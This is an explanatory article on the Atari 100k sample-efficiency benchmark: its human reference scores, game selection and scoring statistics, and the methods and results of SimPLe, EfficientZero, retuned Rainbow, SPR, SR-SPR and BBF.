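# Learning Atari games from two hours of play: the Atari 100k benchmark, EfficientZero and BBF

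## The benchmark and the human score it is measured against

Atari 100k is a benchmark that measures how well a computer program plays 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, after about two hours of practice at each game. Researchers use it to study sample efficiency, which is how well a program performs after a given amount of experience, regardless of computing time. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark together with SimPLe, a program that practises inside a learned simulation of each game. Papers usually report results relative to the scores of a professional games tester, who also had about two hours of practice per game.

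### How a program learns to play

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. On Atari, the program receives the picture on the screen, usually with the previous three so that it can detect movement, and chooses a joystick action from a set that ranges from 3 in Freeway to 18 in Alien. An emulator (software that reproduces the console) carries out that action for four frames, then returns the next picture and any points gained, which serve as the reward. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so the program makes 15 decisions, called environment steps, per second of play. It receives no rules and no description of the objects on the screen.

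A neural network turns pictures into choices. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

in which the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Small differences in γ go a long way. A point scored one minute from now lies 900 steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about a ten-thousandth of a point, and with γ = 0.9999 for about nine tenths.

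Researchers normally train a new network for each game, using the same algorithm and settings. A program's score on 26 games therefore reflects the results of 26 separately trained networks, and what one network learns in Breakout does not help another play Pong.

### The training budgets in hours

An Atari 100k program gets 100,000 environment steps per game. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, that is 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes of play. Kaiser and colleagues used slightly more for SimPLe, collecting 16 batches of 6,400 steps, or about 114 minutes. Only play in the real game counts toward the budget, so researchers may train the network on the recorded frames as many times as their computing resources allow.

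Earlier programs trained on far more than two hours of play. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which reached the tester's level on many Atari games in 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts that at around 925 hours of play. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human score within a billion frames on some games, such as Boxing, but needed 78 billion on the game that took it longest.

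| Training | Frames per game | Hours at 60 frames a second | Multiple of Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 1.85 | 1 |
| DQN | 200 million | 926 | 500 |
| Agent57, when 51 games had passed the human score | 5 billion | 23,000 | 12,500 |
| Agent57, when all 57 had | 78 billion | 361,000 | 195,000 |

The last row equals about 41 years of continuous play. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) used that much play to train the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The best earlier programs had beaten it on 51 or 52 and often learned nothing on the rest. Agent57 trains 32 ways of playing side by side, from ones that seek out unfamiliar screens to ones that only chase points, and a selection rule favours whichever has scored best lately. It passed the human score on 51 games first, then on games such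 as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where a player may need hundreds of actions to score the first point. Skiing came last. Its reward arrives only at the end of the run, so the program needs a discount factor very close to 1, which makes the reward totals it learns from noisier and the learning slower.

The tester had practised Skiing for about two hours. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues named data efficiency as a direction for further work, and Agent57 was slow to learn other games too. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which presents a faster successor, lists Agent57's scores after a billion frames, 2,500 times the Atari 100k budget. By then it scored 3,094 points on Alien and 330 on Amidar, against human reference scores of 7,128 and 1,720.

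### The tester and the test

*Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes DeepMind's description of the human test. The tester practised each game for around two hours and then played about 20 episodes (games from start to finish) of at most five minutes each. The human score is the average over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the program, at 60 frames a second and with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

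Tracing Atari 100k's human scores back to this person takes some care. Kaiser and colleagues copied them from a 2018 paper by Pohlen and colleagues, where the column is headed "Avg. Human" and the player isn't identified. Ye and colleagues print the same scores with one more decimal place, as does *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the program BBF. Both papers describe the reference as a human with two hours of practice. The random-play scores differ more between papers. For the game Hero, Kaiser and colleagues give 224.6 points, while the two later papers give 1,027.0.

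The programs are also allowed more time per episode than the tester was. Ye and colleagues let an episode run for up to 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, which is six times the tester's limit. In a game that lasts as long as the player survives, a program can keep collecting points well after the tester had to stop. How much this inflates the programs' scores relative to the tester's will vary from game to game, so a single correction factor would not fix it.

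Other differences favour the human, even when practice time is equal. Kaiser and colleagues point out that people already know that balls roll and that bullets destroy aliens, whereas the network starts from random weights. But the tester was probably not a top player. Grace searched online and found higher scores for a few of the games, though those players may have had more than five minutes.

### Which 26 games

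The standard Atari set was chosen fairly neutrally. According to Grace, its designers drew 50 of the games at random from 123 eligible titles. Kaiser and colleagues instead chose 26 games that they describe as solvable with existing methods. According to a footnote, they kept a game if either SimPLe or Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN, did better than random play on it within 100,000 steps. Their results table still lists some of the excluded games, such as Ice Hockey, where every version of SimPLe did worse than random play.

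So the selection removed games on which neither SimPLe nor Rainbow could make initial progress, and these disproportionately have rare rewards. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture are missing, as are Skiing and Solaris, where the consequences of an action show up late. Of the ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call their "challenging set", only Freeway, Pong and Private Eye are in Atari 100k.

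Schwarzer and colleagues measured the effect by running BBF on the other 29 games of a 55-game version of the standard set. It did markedly worse there than on the 26. The left-out games are harder. Tuning BBF to the benchmark can't fully explain the drop, because DQN, which predates the benchmark, showed an even larger one.

Atari 100k also leaves out sticky actions, a setting in which the game repeats the previous action with 25% probability. Sticky actions are meant to stop agents from succeeding with memorized sequences of moves, which can work because the emulator otherwise responds the same way every time.

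### Turning scores into one number

Points in Pong and points in Alien are on different scales, so researchers convert each score to a human-normalized score:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In an invented game, Harbour Pilot, random joystick movements earn 200 points on average and the tester earned 1,200. A program that averages 700 points gets (700 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 0.5. One that averages 3,200 gets 3, and one that averages 100, worse than random, gets −0.1. Some papers write this score as a percentage, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* does for DQN.

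A normalized score of 1 is much harder to reach in some games than in others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the tester scored −4,336.9 and the best possible result is −3,272, so perfect play would earn a normalized score of only 1.08. In Beam Rider, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, reached about 275.

This spread makes it hard to sum up a program in one figure. The mean averages the runs for each game and then averages the games, so a few very high scores can dominate it. Across the 57 games, MuZero has a higher mean than Agent57 (about 57 against 48), though it beat the human score on only 51 of them and did no better than random play on Venture. The median is the middle of the per-game averages. A few very high scores have little effect on it, but a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

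Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended two replacements. For the interquartile mean (IQM), one pools the normalized scores from all games and all training runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages what remains. With 100 runs on each of 26 games there are 2,600 scores, and the IQM is the average of the middle 1,300. The optimality gap measures the shortfall from human level. For M games and N runs per game, with normalized scores x, it is

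$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\; 1 - x_{m,n}).$$

A run that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the sum, while a run that scores 1 or more adds nothing. High scores in one game therefore cannot make up for low scores in another, and the gap reaches zero only when every run at least matches the tester's score.

An IQM of 1, which papers often call human-level or superhuman performance, is a weaker result. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the quarters the IQM discards contain almost all runs of the same games each time. Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull are regularly in the top quarter. Trimming meant to guard against flukes therefore comes close to removing a fixed list of games, including some on which programs reliably fail. In Private Eye, for example, the human score is 69,571, and the best of the seven programs that Ye and colleagues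 compare scores 218. The optimality gap counts this as a shortfall of almost 1, but the IQM can exclude it entirely.

### Why a few runs mislead

Two training runs of the same program on the same game can end with very different scores, because chance affects both the initial network and the actions the program tries. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues examined published Atari 100k results, most came from 3 or 5 runs. They trained five leading programs 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much a published score could depend on luck.

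Several published medians were well above or below what a larger sample of runs implied. The larger sample also suggests that Data-Efficient Rainbow may be better than OTRainbow, another retuned version of Rainbow, contrary to the published ranking. Small samples also bias the median. For a program called SPR, going from 5 runs to 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, about 36% of SPR's average lead over a rival.

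Researchers had tended to assume that 20 or 30 runs would settle such questions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians require 50 to 100, more than most groups can pay for. When they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by 10%, they needed 100 runs to detect the difference reliably with the median. They needed far fewer with the IQM, which is a large part of the reason to use it. They also asked researchers to report confidence intervals instead of single numbers.

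Some apparent progress came from differences in scoring rather than from chance. Researchers usually score a program at the end of training, but some groups reported the best score it reached during training, as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did for Agent57. CURL, another of the five programs, appeared to beat Data-Efficient Rainbow because of a scoring method of this kind. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Data-Efficient Rainbow in the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

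Scores are still averaged over different numbers of runs. In the comparison Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2023, the BBF scores are averages over 50 runs per game, while the scores for EfficientZero, developed by Ye and colleagues, are averages over 3.

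## Programs that learn a model of the game: SimPLe and EfficientZero

SimPLe and EfficientZero are both model-based programs, meaning that they learn to predict the game and then use the predictions to practise or plan. This suits Atari 100k because predicted play does not count towards the two-hour limit. The risk is that a network trained on so little play will predict badly, and a program that practises on its predictions will learn behaviour that doesn't work in the real game.

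### SimPLe: practice inside predicted video

SimPLe works in 15 rounds, each with three stages:

1. The program plays 6,400 steps of the real game (about seven minutes) with its latest policy, the network that chooses actions.
2. It trains a second network, the world model, on the recordings. Given the last four frames and an action, the world model predicts the next frame and the reward.
3. It improves the policy by trial and error inside the world model, with a standard model-free method called PPO.

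The program plays an extra batch of random moves before the first round. Later rounds matter because random play rarely gets far into a game, and the world model can only learn about situations the program has reached.

The third stage uses far more play than the first. In an ordinary round, 16 copies of the policy each play 50 predicted steps, and SimPLe repeats this 1,000 times, for 800,000 steps. Two rounds are twice as long and the last is three times as long, so the total across all rounds is 15.2 million steps. That is nearly 150 predicted steps for every real one, or about 280 hours of play.

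The rollouts (stretches of predicted play) are short because errors compound. Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Suppose the world model has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. A 50-step rollout then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-step rollout almost certainly does. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a wrong frame may look unlike anything in the recordings, which makes the next prediction worse.

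Kaiser and colleagues restarted the simulation from a randomly chosen real frame, typically every 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds of play. To partly make up for stopping early, they added an estimate of later rewards at the last step. They also fed the world model some of its own predicted frames during training so that it would handle imperfect input better. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well as 50, and 100 was slightly worse. On Seaquest, 1,000-step rollouts without random restarts did much worse.

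In Pong, the world model sometimes predicted that the ball would split in two, but the policy still learned to play. Small objects caused more trouble in Battle Zone and Atlantis, where bullets tended to vanish from the predicted frames. In Private Eye, where the player jumps between scenes, the model struggled to predict the new scene.

SimPLe's mean normalized score is usually given as 0.443 and its median as 0.144, the figures in Ye and colleagues' comparison. These are a little generous, because the per-game scores behind them match the better of two versions of SimPLe on each game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) uses one version throughout and lists a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.13.

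Scores also differed greatly between runs, which the averages don't show. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side, which random play almost never does. In some runs the chicken crossed by chance, the world model learned from the crossing, and the policy went on to reach the maximum score. In one failed run the chicken walked to the second lane and stayed there until a car hit it.

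### MuZero: planning without pictures

SimPLe's model learns largely to predict pixels, most of which are irrelevant to the score. EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which predicts hidden states instead of images. One network turns the recent frames into a hidden state *s*, an array of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second predicts the next hidden state, *ŝ*, from a hidden state and an action. Others predict the reward *r*, the value *v* (the expected sum of later rewards) and a policy *p*, which gives a probability for each action.

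MuZero uses these networks to look ahead before it acts, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current hidden state, it follows a path of imagined actions, choosing at each point the action that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here Q is the action's average return so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c is about 1.25 in EfficientZero. The second term is large when P is high and the search has seldom tried the action. When the path reaches a new position, the networks predict its reward, value and policy, and the search updates the averages along the path. EfficientZero repeats this process 50 times per decision, without taking any actions in the real game.

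The search tries good actions more often, so its visit counts form a better policy than the network's first guess. Training then pulls the network toward them. The full loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\ell_{\text{reward}}(r_t, u_t) + \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{policy}}(p_t, \pi_t) + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{value}}(v_t, z_t),$$

where each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target, and the λs are fixed weights. The targets are the real reward *u*, the search's visit distribution π and a value target *z*. The value target adds up the next *k* recorded rewards and uses the network's own estimate for the rest:

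$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}.$$

MuZero works poorly with only two hours of play. In Ye and colleagues' implementation, it reached a mean score of 0.562 and a median of 0.227 on Atari 100k.

### EfficientZero's three changes

Ye and colleagues traced the weakness to three causes and made one change for each.

**The consistency loss.** MuZero's hidden states learn only from rewards, values and policies. In many games most rewards are zero, and early in training the value and policy targets are unreliable. But the recordings also contain the next frame, and the program can use it. EfficientZero encodes that frame into a hidden state and trains the predicted hidden state to match it:

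$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}} = -\cos\big(\text{sg}(P_1(s_{t+1})),\ P_2(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1}))\big).$$

P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that training treats the encoded frame as a fixed target. This loss is self-supervised, so it needs no score. It also carries much more information than a reward, since a hidden state in EfficientZero has 2,304 numbers. Ye and colleagues checked its effect by training a separate network to turn hidden states back into pictures. With the consistency loss, predicted states gave recognizable frames up to five steps ahead. Without it, only states encoded from real frames gave recognizable pictures.

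**The value prefix.** MuZero predicts the reward of each future step separately. In Pong it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, and hard to say on exactly which step the point will be lost. For planning the exact step hardly matters, because the search adds the rewards up anyway. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum directly from the sequence of hidden states:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} = f(s_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{s}_{t+k-1}),$$

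where *f* is an LSTM, a type of network that reads sequences. On a fixed set of Pong recordings, step-by-step prediction fitted the training data better, but the value prefix was much more accurate on recordings held back for testing.

**The off-policy correction.** The value target contains rewards from recorded play, and an older, weaker policy may have produced the recording. If that policy missed the ball four steps later, the target is too low for a policy that would have hit it. A program with a small budget has to reuse old recordings heavily, which makes this worse. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards, *l* instead of *k*, when the recording is old, and takes the rest from a fresh search with the current networks:

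$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} u_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l v^{\text{search}}_{t+l}.$$

The number *l* starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training updates since the recording, to a minimum of 1. For Up N Down recordings made early in training, the correction cut the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569. In a test on eight games, shortening *l* seemed to matter more than the fresh search. On Q\*bert, for example, removing the shortening lowered the score from 15,269 to 7,945, while removing the fresh search lowered it only to 14,738.

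Ye and colleagues then ran an ablation on all 26 games, removing one change at a time:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |

The consistency loss clearly matters most, but the reasons for the other effects are less certain. In Ye and colleagues' tests, removing the value prefix lowered the Pong score from 20.1 to 16.8, still above the human score, but cut the Q\*bert score by more than half. This is the opposite of the pattern they suggest, in which the value prefix helps in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and matters less where rewards are frequent, as in Q\*bert.

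### The headline score, game by game

EfficientZero's mean of 1.943 became known as "194.3% of human performance". The games behind it are very uneven:

| Game | Human | EfficientZero | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 414.1 | 14.3 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 13,004 | 7.07 |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 52.7 | 4.38 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.1 | 1.16 |
| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 13,782 | 1.02 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
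| Bank Heist | 753 | 351 | 0.46 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 809 | 0.08 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,100 | 0.02 |

Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing account for half of the sum of EfficientZero's human-normalized scores across the 26 games. Without Breakout, its mean score falls from 1.94 to about 1.45. EfficientZero beats the human score in 14 games, but in eight of the other 12 its normalized score is below 0.25.

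The median of 1.09 is the midpoint between Pong and Q\*bert, the two middle games, so it depends heavily on how a few runs of Q\*bert happened to go. In the conference proceedings, Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%, but the later version and the abstract on the conference's website give 194.3% and 109.0%. Most of the change in the median comes from Q\*bert, whose score dropped from 15,458 to 13,782. The later version is still slightly inconsistent, because its three Q\*bert runs average 14,449, which would put the median at about 1.12 rather than 1.09.

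Scores on other games varied more between runs. The three Asterix runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. On Up N Down, two runs nearly doubled the human score and the third was below it.

Even so, EfficientZero improved on SimPLe, which beat the human score in only two games, even counting the better of its versions for each game. DQN, with 500 times as much play, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on the same 26 games. EfficientZero came close to that mean and passed the median.

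### Model-based programs since EfficientZero

EfficientZero V2 (2024) keeps the tree search and extends the method to continuous control, such as simulated robots. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its mean score as 242.8% and its median as 128.6%. The per-game scores in the same table give about 268% and 123%, so neither pair should be treated as exact. Most of the gain over EfficientZero comes from games where EfficientZero already beat the human score. Asterix rose from 25,558 points to 61,810 and Demon Attack from 13,004 to 22,773, while the number of games above the human score rose from 14 to 15.

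Most other recent work has returned to SimPLe's approach of training a policy inside a learned simulation, but uses better simulations. Burchi and Timofte's EMERALD turns each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of codes and predicts the next grid in three passes, keeping the most confident guesses and revising the rest. Its policy learns from these codes in rollouts of 15 steps. EMERALD reached a mean of 1.34 and a median of 0.51. Burchi and Timofte call EfficientZero V2 the state of the art but compare EMERALD only with programs that do not search ahead.

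Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, make the same exclusion. They took an existing program, Simulus, whose network predicts the next frame, and trained it to also predict which pixels will change significantly. This version, EASimulus, raised the mean from 1.609 to 1.818, with about half of the gain coming from Breakout. Peng and colleagues say its interquartile mean of 1.004 is the first above the human level for a model-based method. That is true only if methods that use search are excluded, since EfficientZero's per-game averages give an interquartile mean of roughly 1.03.

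Mixture-of-World Models trains a single model on all 26 games together, with the usual 100,000 steps in each, instead of one network per game. The model receives a label for each game and uses 3 of 12 specialist networks, followed by a shared one. Its mean score is 110.4% and its median 37.7%. STORM, a 2023 program that needs 26 separate models and about twice the storage, scored 114.3% and 42.5% when Zhang and colleagues retrained it. So a single model can handle all the games with roughly the same result, but there is no sign that practice at one game reduced the play needed for another. Removing the shared network made only a modest difference, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how little the games have in common.

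| Program | Year | Tree search | Mean | Median | Games above human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (better of two versions) | 2019 | No | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| EMERALD | 2025 | No | 1.34 | 0.51 | 11 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | No | 1.82 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Mixture-of-World Models | 2026 | No | 1.10 | 0.38 | 8 |

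The programs do not all beat the human score in the same games. EMERALD beats it in Kangaroo and Freeway, but neither version of EfficientZero does. In nine games, no model-based program in these papers' tables reaches the human score: Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest.

### Scores at a single budget

A score after 100,000 steps measures how well a program plays at that point. It does not show whether the program is still improving, or which of two programs would lead with more play. Kaiser and colleagues also tested SimPLe with other amounts of play. It played poorly after 20,000 steps, but almost as well after 50,000 as after 100,000. By 500,000 steps, PPO trained directly on the real game had caught up. How much EfficientZero's components help also depends on the amount of data. Ye and colleagues found that with plentiful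 data, the value prefix helped mainly early in training and the off-policy correction was unnecessary.

Small differences between programs' scores are not meaningful just because the programs had the same amount of play. STORM's original mean was 126.7%, but Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop STORM, got only 114.3% with its official code and settings. On Private Eye, the original average was 7,781 points and theirs was 100. The gap between the two STORM means is about three times the gap between the retrained STORM and Mixture-of-World Models.

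The two-hour limit also applies to each training run separately, and excludes the play researchers use while designing a program. Kaiser and colleagues' results table covers eight versions of SimPLe, each trained five times per game. Together, these runs used about 76 hours of play per game, all of which could inform the choice of design.

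## Programs that learn action values directly: from retuned Rainbow to BBF

SimPLe used two hours of real play to give its policy about 280 hours of practice on predicted play. The model-free programs that Kaiser and colleagues compared it with had no such extra practice, although the benchmark lets a program train on its recordings any number of times. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, and Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, retuned Rainbow to learn more often from stored play. Each retuned Rainbow did better than the final version of SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and worse in the other 13.

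### Q-learning and replay

Rainbow, like DQN, learns by Q-learning. Its network takes the recent frames *s* and outputs a number Q(s, a) for every action *a*. The number estimates the discounted points the program will collect if it takes that action now and the best-rated action from then on. To play, the program picks the action with the highest number, apart from some random exploration. To learn, it moves the number toward a target based on what happened next:

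$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n}, a).$$

This has the same form as EfficientZero's value target, except that the estimate at the end is the highest Q-value. The number of recorded rewards, *n*, is the update horizon. Suppose *n* is 1, γ is 0.99, a shot earns one point, and the highest Q-value in the next frame is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the shot's Q-value was 5, training raises it slightly.

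The program stores every step in a replay buffer. Because consecutive frames are nearly identical, it trains on random batches from the buffer, usually of 32 steps. The network's own estimates form part of its training target, so its errors can compound. DQN therefore computes the target with a target network, an older copy that it updates only periodically.

Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that a replay buffer is a limited kind of model. Given a recorded frame and action, a perfect model would return what the buffer contains, and an imperfect one would return something worse. So a program that uses its model only to generate steps from recorded frames should learn no better than one that replays the recordings. This argument doesn't fully apply to SimPLe, whose rollouts continue for 50 steps and include actions that are not in the recordings. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models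 to be more useful for looking ahead before acting, which is how EfficientZero later used one.

Their program, Data-Efficient Rainbow, makes one update per step instead of one every four steps. It starts learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and its update horizon is 20 steps instead of 3. Over a full run it replays 3.2 million steps, about a fifth as many as SimPLe predicts. Keeping one update every four steps but making batches four times larger gave a significantly lower score, so the gain did not come just from processing more data. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported beating SimPLe in 17 games, but they compared against the scores in SimPLe's first preprint, and Kaiser and colleagues later improved those scores.

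Kielak's version, OTRainbow, makes eight updates per step. Kielak concluded that SimPLe's advantage had come from extra updates and not from its world model. In Freeway, where Kaiser and colleagues had reported their largest gain over Rainbow, OTRainbow scored 25 points to SimPLe's 16.7. It also finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Part of the original gap arose because Kaiser and colleagues had tuned their Rainbow for 1 million steps, ten times the benchmark's budget.

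Despite the even split, the two programs' scores differed widely in some games. SimPLe was far ahead in Pong (12.8 to 1.3) and Crazy Climber (62,584 to 21,328), and OTRainbow was far ahead in Hero (6,459 to 2,657) and Demon Attack (712 to 208). A program could therefore match SimPLe overall without a world model, but the two may have got their scores for different reasons, particularly as SimPLe trains its policy with PPO instead of Q-learning.

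### SPR: predictions without planning

More updates extract more from each reward, but most steps in most games have no reward. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added a self-supervised loss to a modified Data-Efficient Rainbow. Their program, SPR, turns the current frames into a hidden state and predicts the next five hidden states from the actions that followed. Training rewards agreement between each prediction *ŷ* and the hidden state *ỹ* computed from the real frames:

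$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(\tilde{y}_{t+k}, \hat{y}_{t+k}).$$

SPR also makes separate random changes to each frame, shifting it by a few pixels and varying its brightness and colour. To predict well, the network has to ignore these changes and keep track of what is happening in the game.

EfficientZero's consistency loss, published a year later, is very similar to SPR's. But EfficientZero searches through its predictions before it acts. Researchers count SPR as model-free because it uses its predictions only in training and chooses actions by their Q-values. SPR had a median score of 0.415, 55% above the previous best, and beat the human score in seven games. In a later set of 100 runs per game, its median was 0.396 and it beat the human score in six games.

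### Why resetting a network helps

SPR makes two updates per step. Making many more tends to hurt performance, because the network fits the first few minutes of play so closely that it learns poorly from later play. Nikishin and colleagues named this problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proposed resetting the last layers of the network to random values at regular intervals. The program keeps its replay buffer, so the reset layers can relearn from everything recorded so far. In tests on simulated control tasks with 128 or 256 updates per step, programs without resets scored close to zero, while programs with resets still learned.

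SR-SPR, which D'Oro and colleagues published in 2023, applies such resets to SPR and adds a milder one for the convolutional layers, the early layers that process the image. This milder reset, called shrink and perturb, moves each weight part of the way toward a fresh random value φ. *PLASTIC* (2023), which presents a related program, gives the formula:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\phi.$$

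SR-SPR uses α = 0.8, so the weights move 20% of the way toward fresh random values. In *PLASTIC*'s tests, shrink and perturb slightly lowered the score at two updates per step but helped at higher replay ratios. Resets let D'Oro and colleagues raise the replay ratio to 16 without losing performance. SR-SPR's interquartile mean (IQM) was 0.544 at a replay ratio of 4, and 0.631 in the comparison Schwarzer and colleagues later published with BBF.

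### How BBF changes SR-SPR

BBF stands for "Bigger, Better, Faster". Schwarzer and colleagues wanted to train a larger network on only two hours of data, which had not worked before. SR-SPR does best at one to two times the standard width, and its score drops sharply as the network grows further. Most of BBF's other changes make it possible to train a large network.

BBF's network has 15 layers instead of the usual three, and each layer is four times wider than in the standard 15-layer design. A network eight times wider than the standard scored about the same but took more computation. BBF makes eight updates per step and resets every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. At each reset, the final layers start again from random values, and the convolutional layers move 50% of the way toward random values, compared with 20% in SR-SPR. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest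 that larger networks need the stronger reset because they fit their data faster.

BBF changes two settings during the 10,000 updates after each reset. One is the update horizon, which falls from 10 steps to 3. A long horizon speeds up learning by passing information about a reward back over many steps at once, but the recorded rewards reflect the choices of older and usually worse policies. A short horizon depends more on the network's own estimates, which are poor just after a reset and improve later, so BBF shortens the horizon as the network recovers. EfficientZero also shortens its horizon, but does so for old recordings.

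Over the same period the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A delay of 1.5 seconds halves a reward's weight at 0.97, while at 0.997 halving it takes a delay of about 15 seconds. The program therefore learns short-term consequences first and adds longer-term ones once it has reasonable estimates to build on.

BBF also uses weight decay, which pulls the network's weights toward zero at every update and so limits overfitting to a small set of recordings. Its target network is a slowly moving average of the main network. SPR did not use a target network, and in SR-SPR it helped only somewhat, but with BBF's larger network it was critical. BBF removes the random noise in SR-SPR's final layers, which was meant to encourage exploration. This had no significant effect on the scores and greatly reduced the computation needed.

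### How often BBF reuses each step

BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 in a run of 100,000 steps. Each update uses a batch of 32 steps, so BBF uses each step about 256 times on average. DQN used each step about eight times. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so it uses each step about 307 times.

| Program | Updates per step | Average uses of each step | IQM | Games above human score |
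|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 1 | 32 | 0.183 | 2 |
| SPR | 2 | 64 | 0.337 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | 16 | 512 | 0.631 | 9 |
| BBF | 8 | 256 | 1.045 | 12 |
| EfficientZero | 1.2 | 307 | 1.020 | 14 |

Data reuse alone does not explain BBF's score. SR-SPR uses each step twice as often as BBF but scores much lower, and OTRainbow, in 2020, reused data as much as BBF does but scored about the same as SimPLe. When Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF and SR-SPR at several replay ratios, both improved with more updates, and BBF scored about 0.45 higher at each ratio.

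### Scores, ablations and computing cost

BBF was the first model-free program with an IQM above 1 on Atari 100k. Its IQM is 0.025 higher than EfficientZero's, but this difference is too small to rank the two, given that EfficientZero's figure comes from three runs per game. On other measures, BBF has the higher mean (2.247 to 1.945) and the smaller optimality gap (0.344 to 0.371), while EfficientZero has the higher median (1.116 to 0.917) and beats the human score in two more games than BBF.

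They also differ in which games they play better than the human. EfficientZero passes the human score in Asterix, Gopher, Kung Fu Master and Q\*bert, where BBF does not. Only BBF passes it in Kangaroo and, narrowly, in Chopper Command, with 7,549 points to the human's 7,388. BBF falls short of the human score in 14 games. Its human-normalized score is 97% in Bank Heist, about 14% in Alien and Amidar, 3% in Seaquest and almost zero in Private Eye.

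In their ablations, Schwarzer and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, with 15 runs per game. Resets clearly mattered, and the falling update horizon did much better than a fixed horizon of 3 or 10. Weight decay helped more at eight updates per step than at two, as one would expect if it limits overfitting.

Removing the SPR loss also lowered the score substantially. Schwarzer and colleagues note that this seems to contradict Li and colleagues (2022), who argued that self-supervision from pixels does not improve performance. More recent evidence supports using prediction, at least for some programs. In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model-free program with and without extra prediction tasks. Its IQM on Atari 100k was 0.23 without them, 0.36 when it also predicted the next frame, and 0.42 when it predicted short-term rewards as well.

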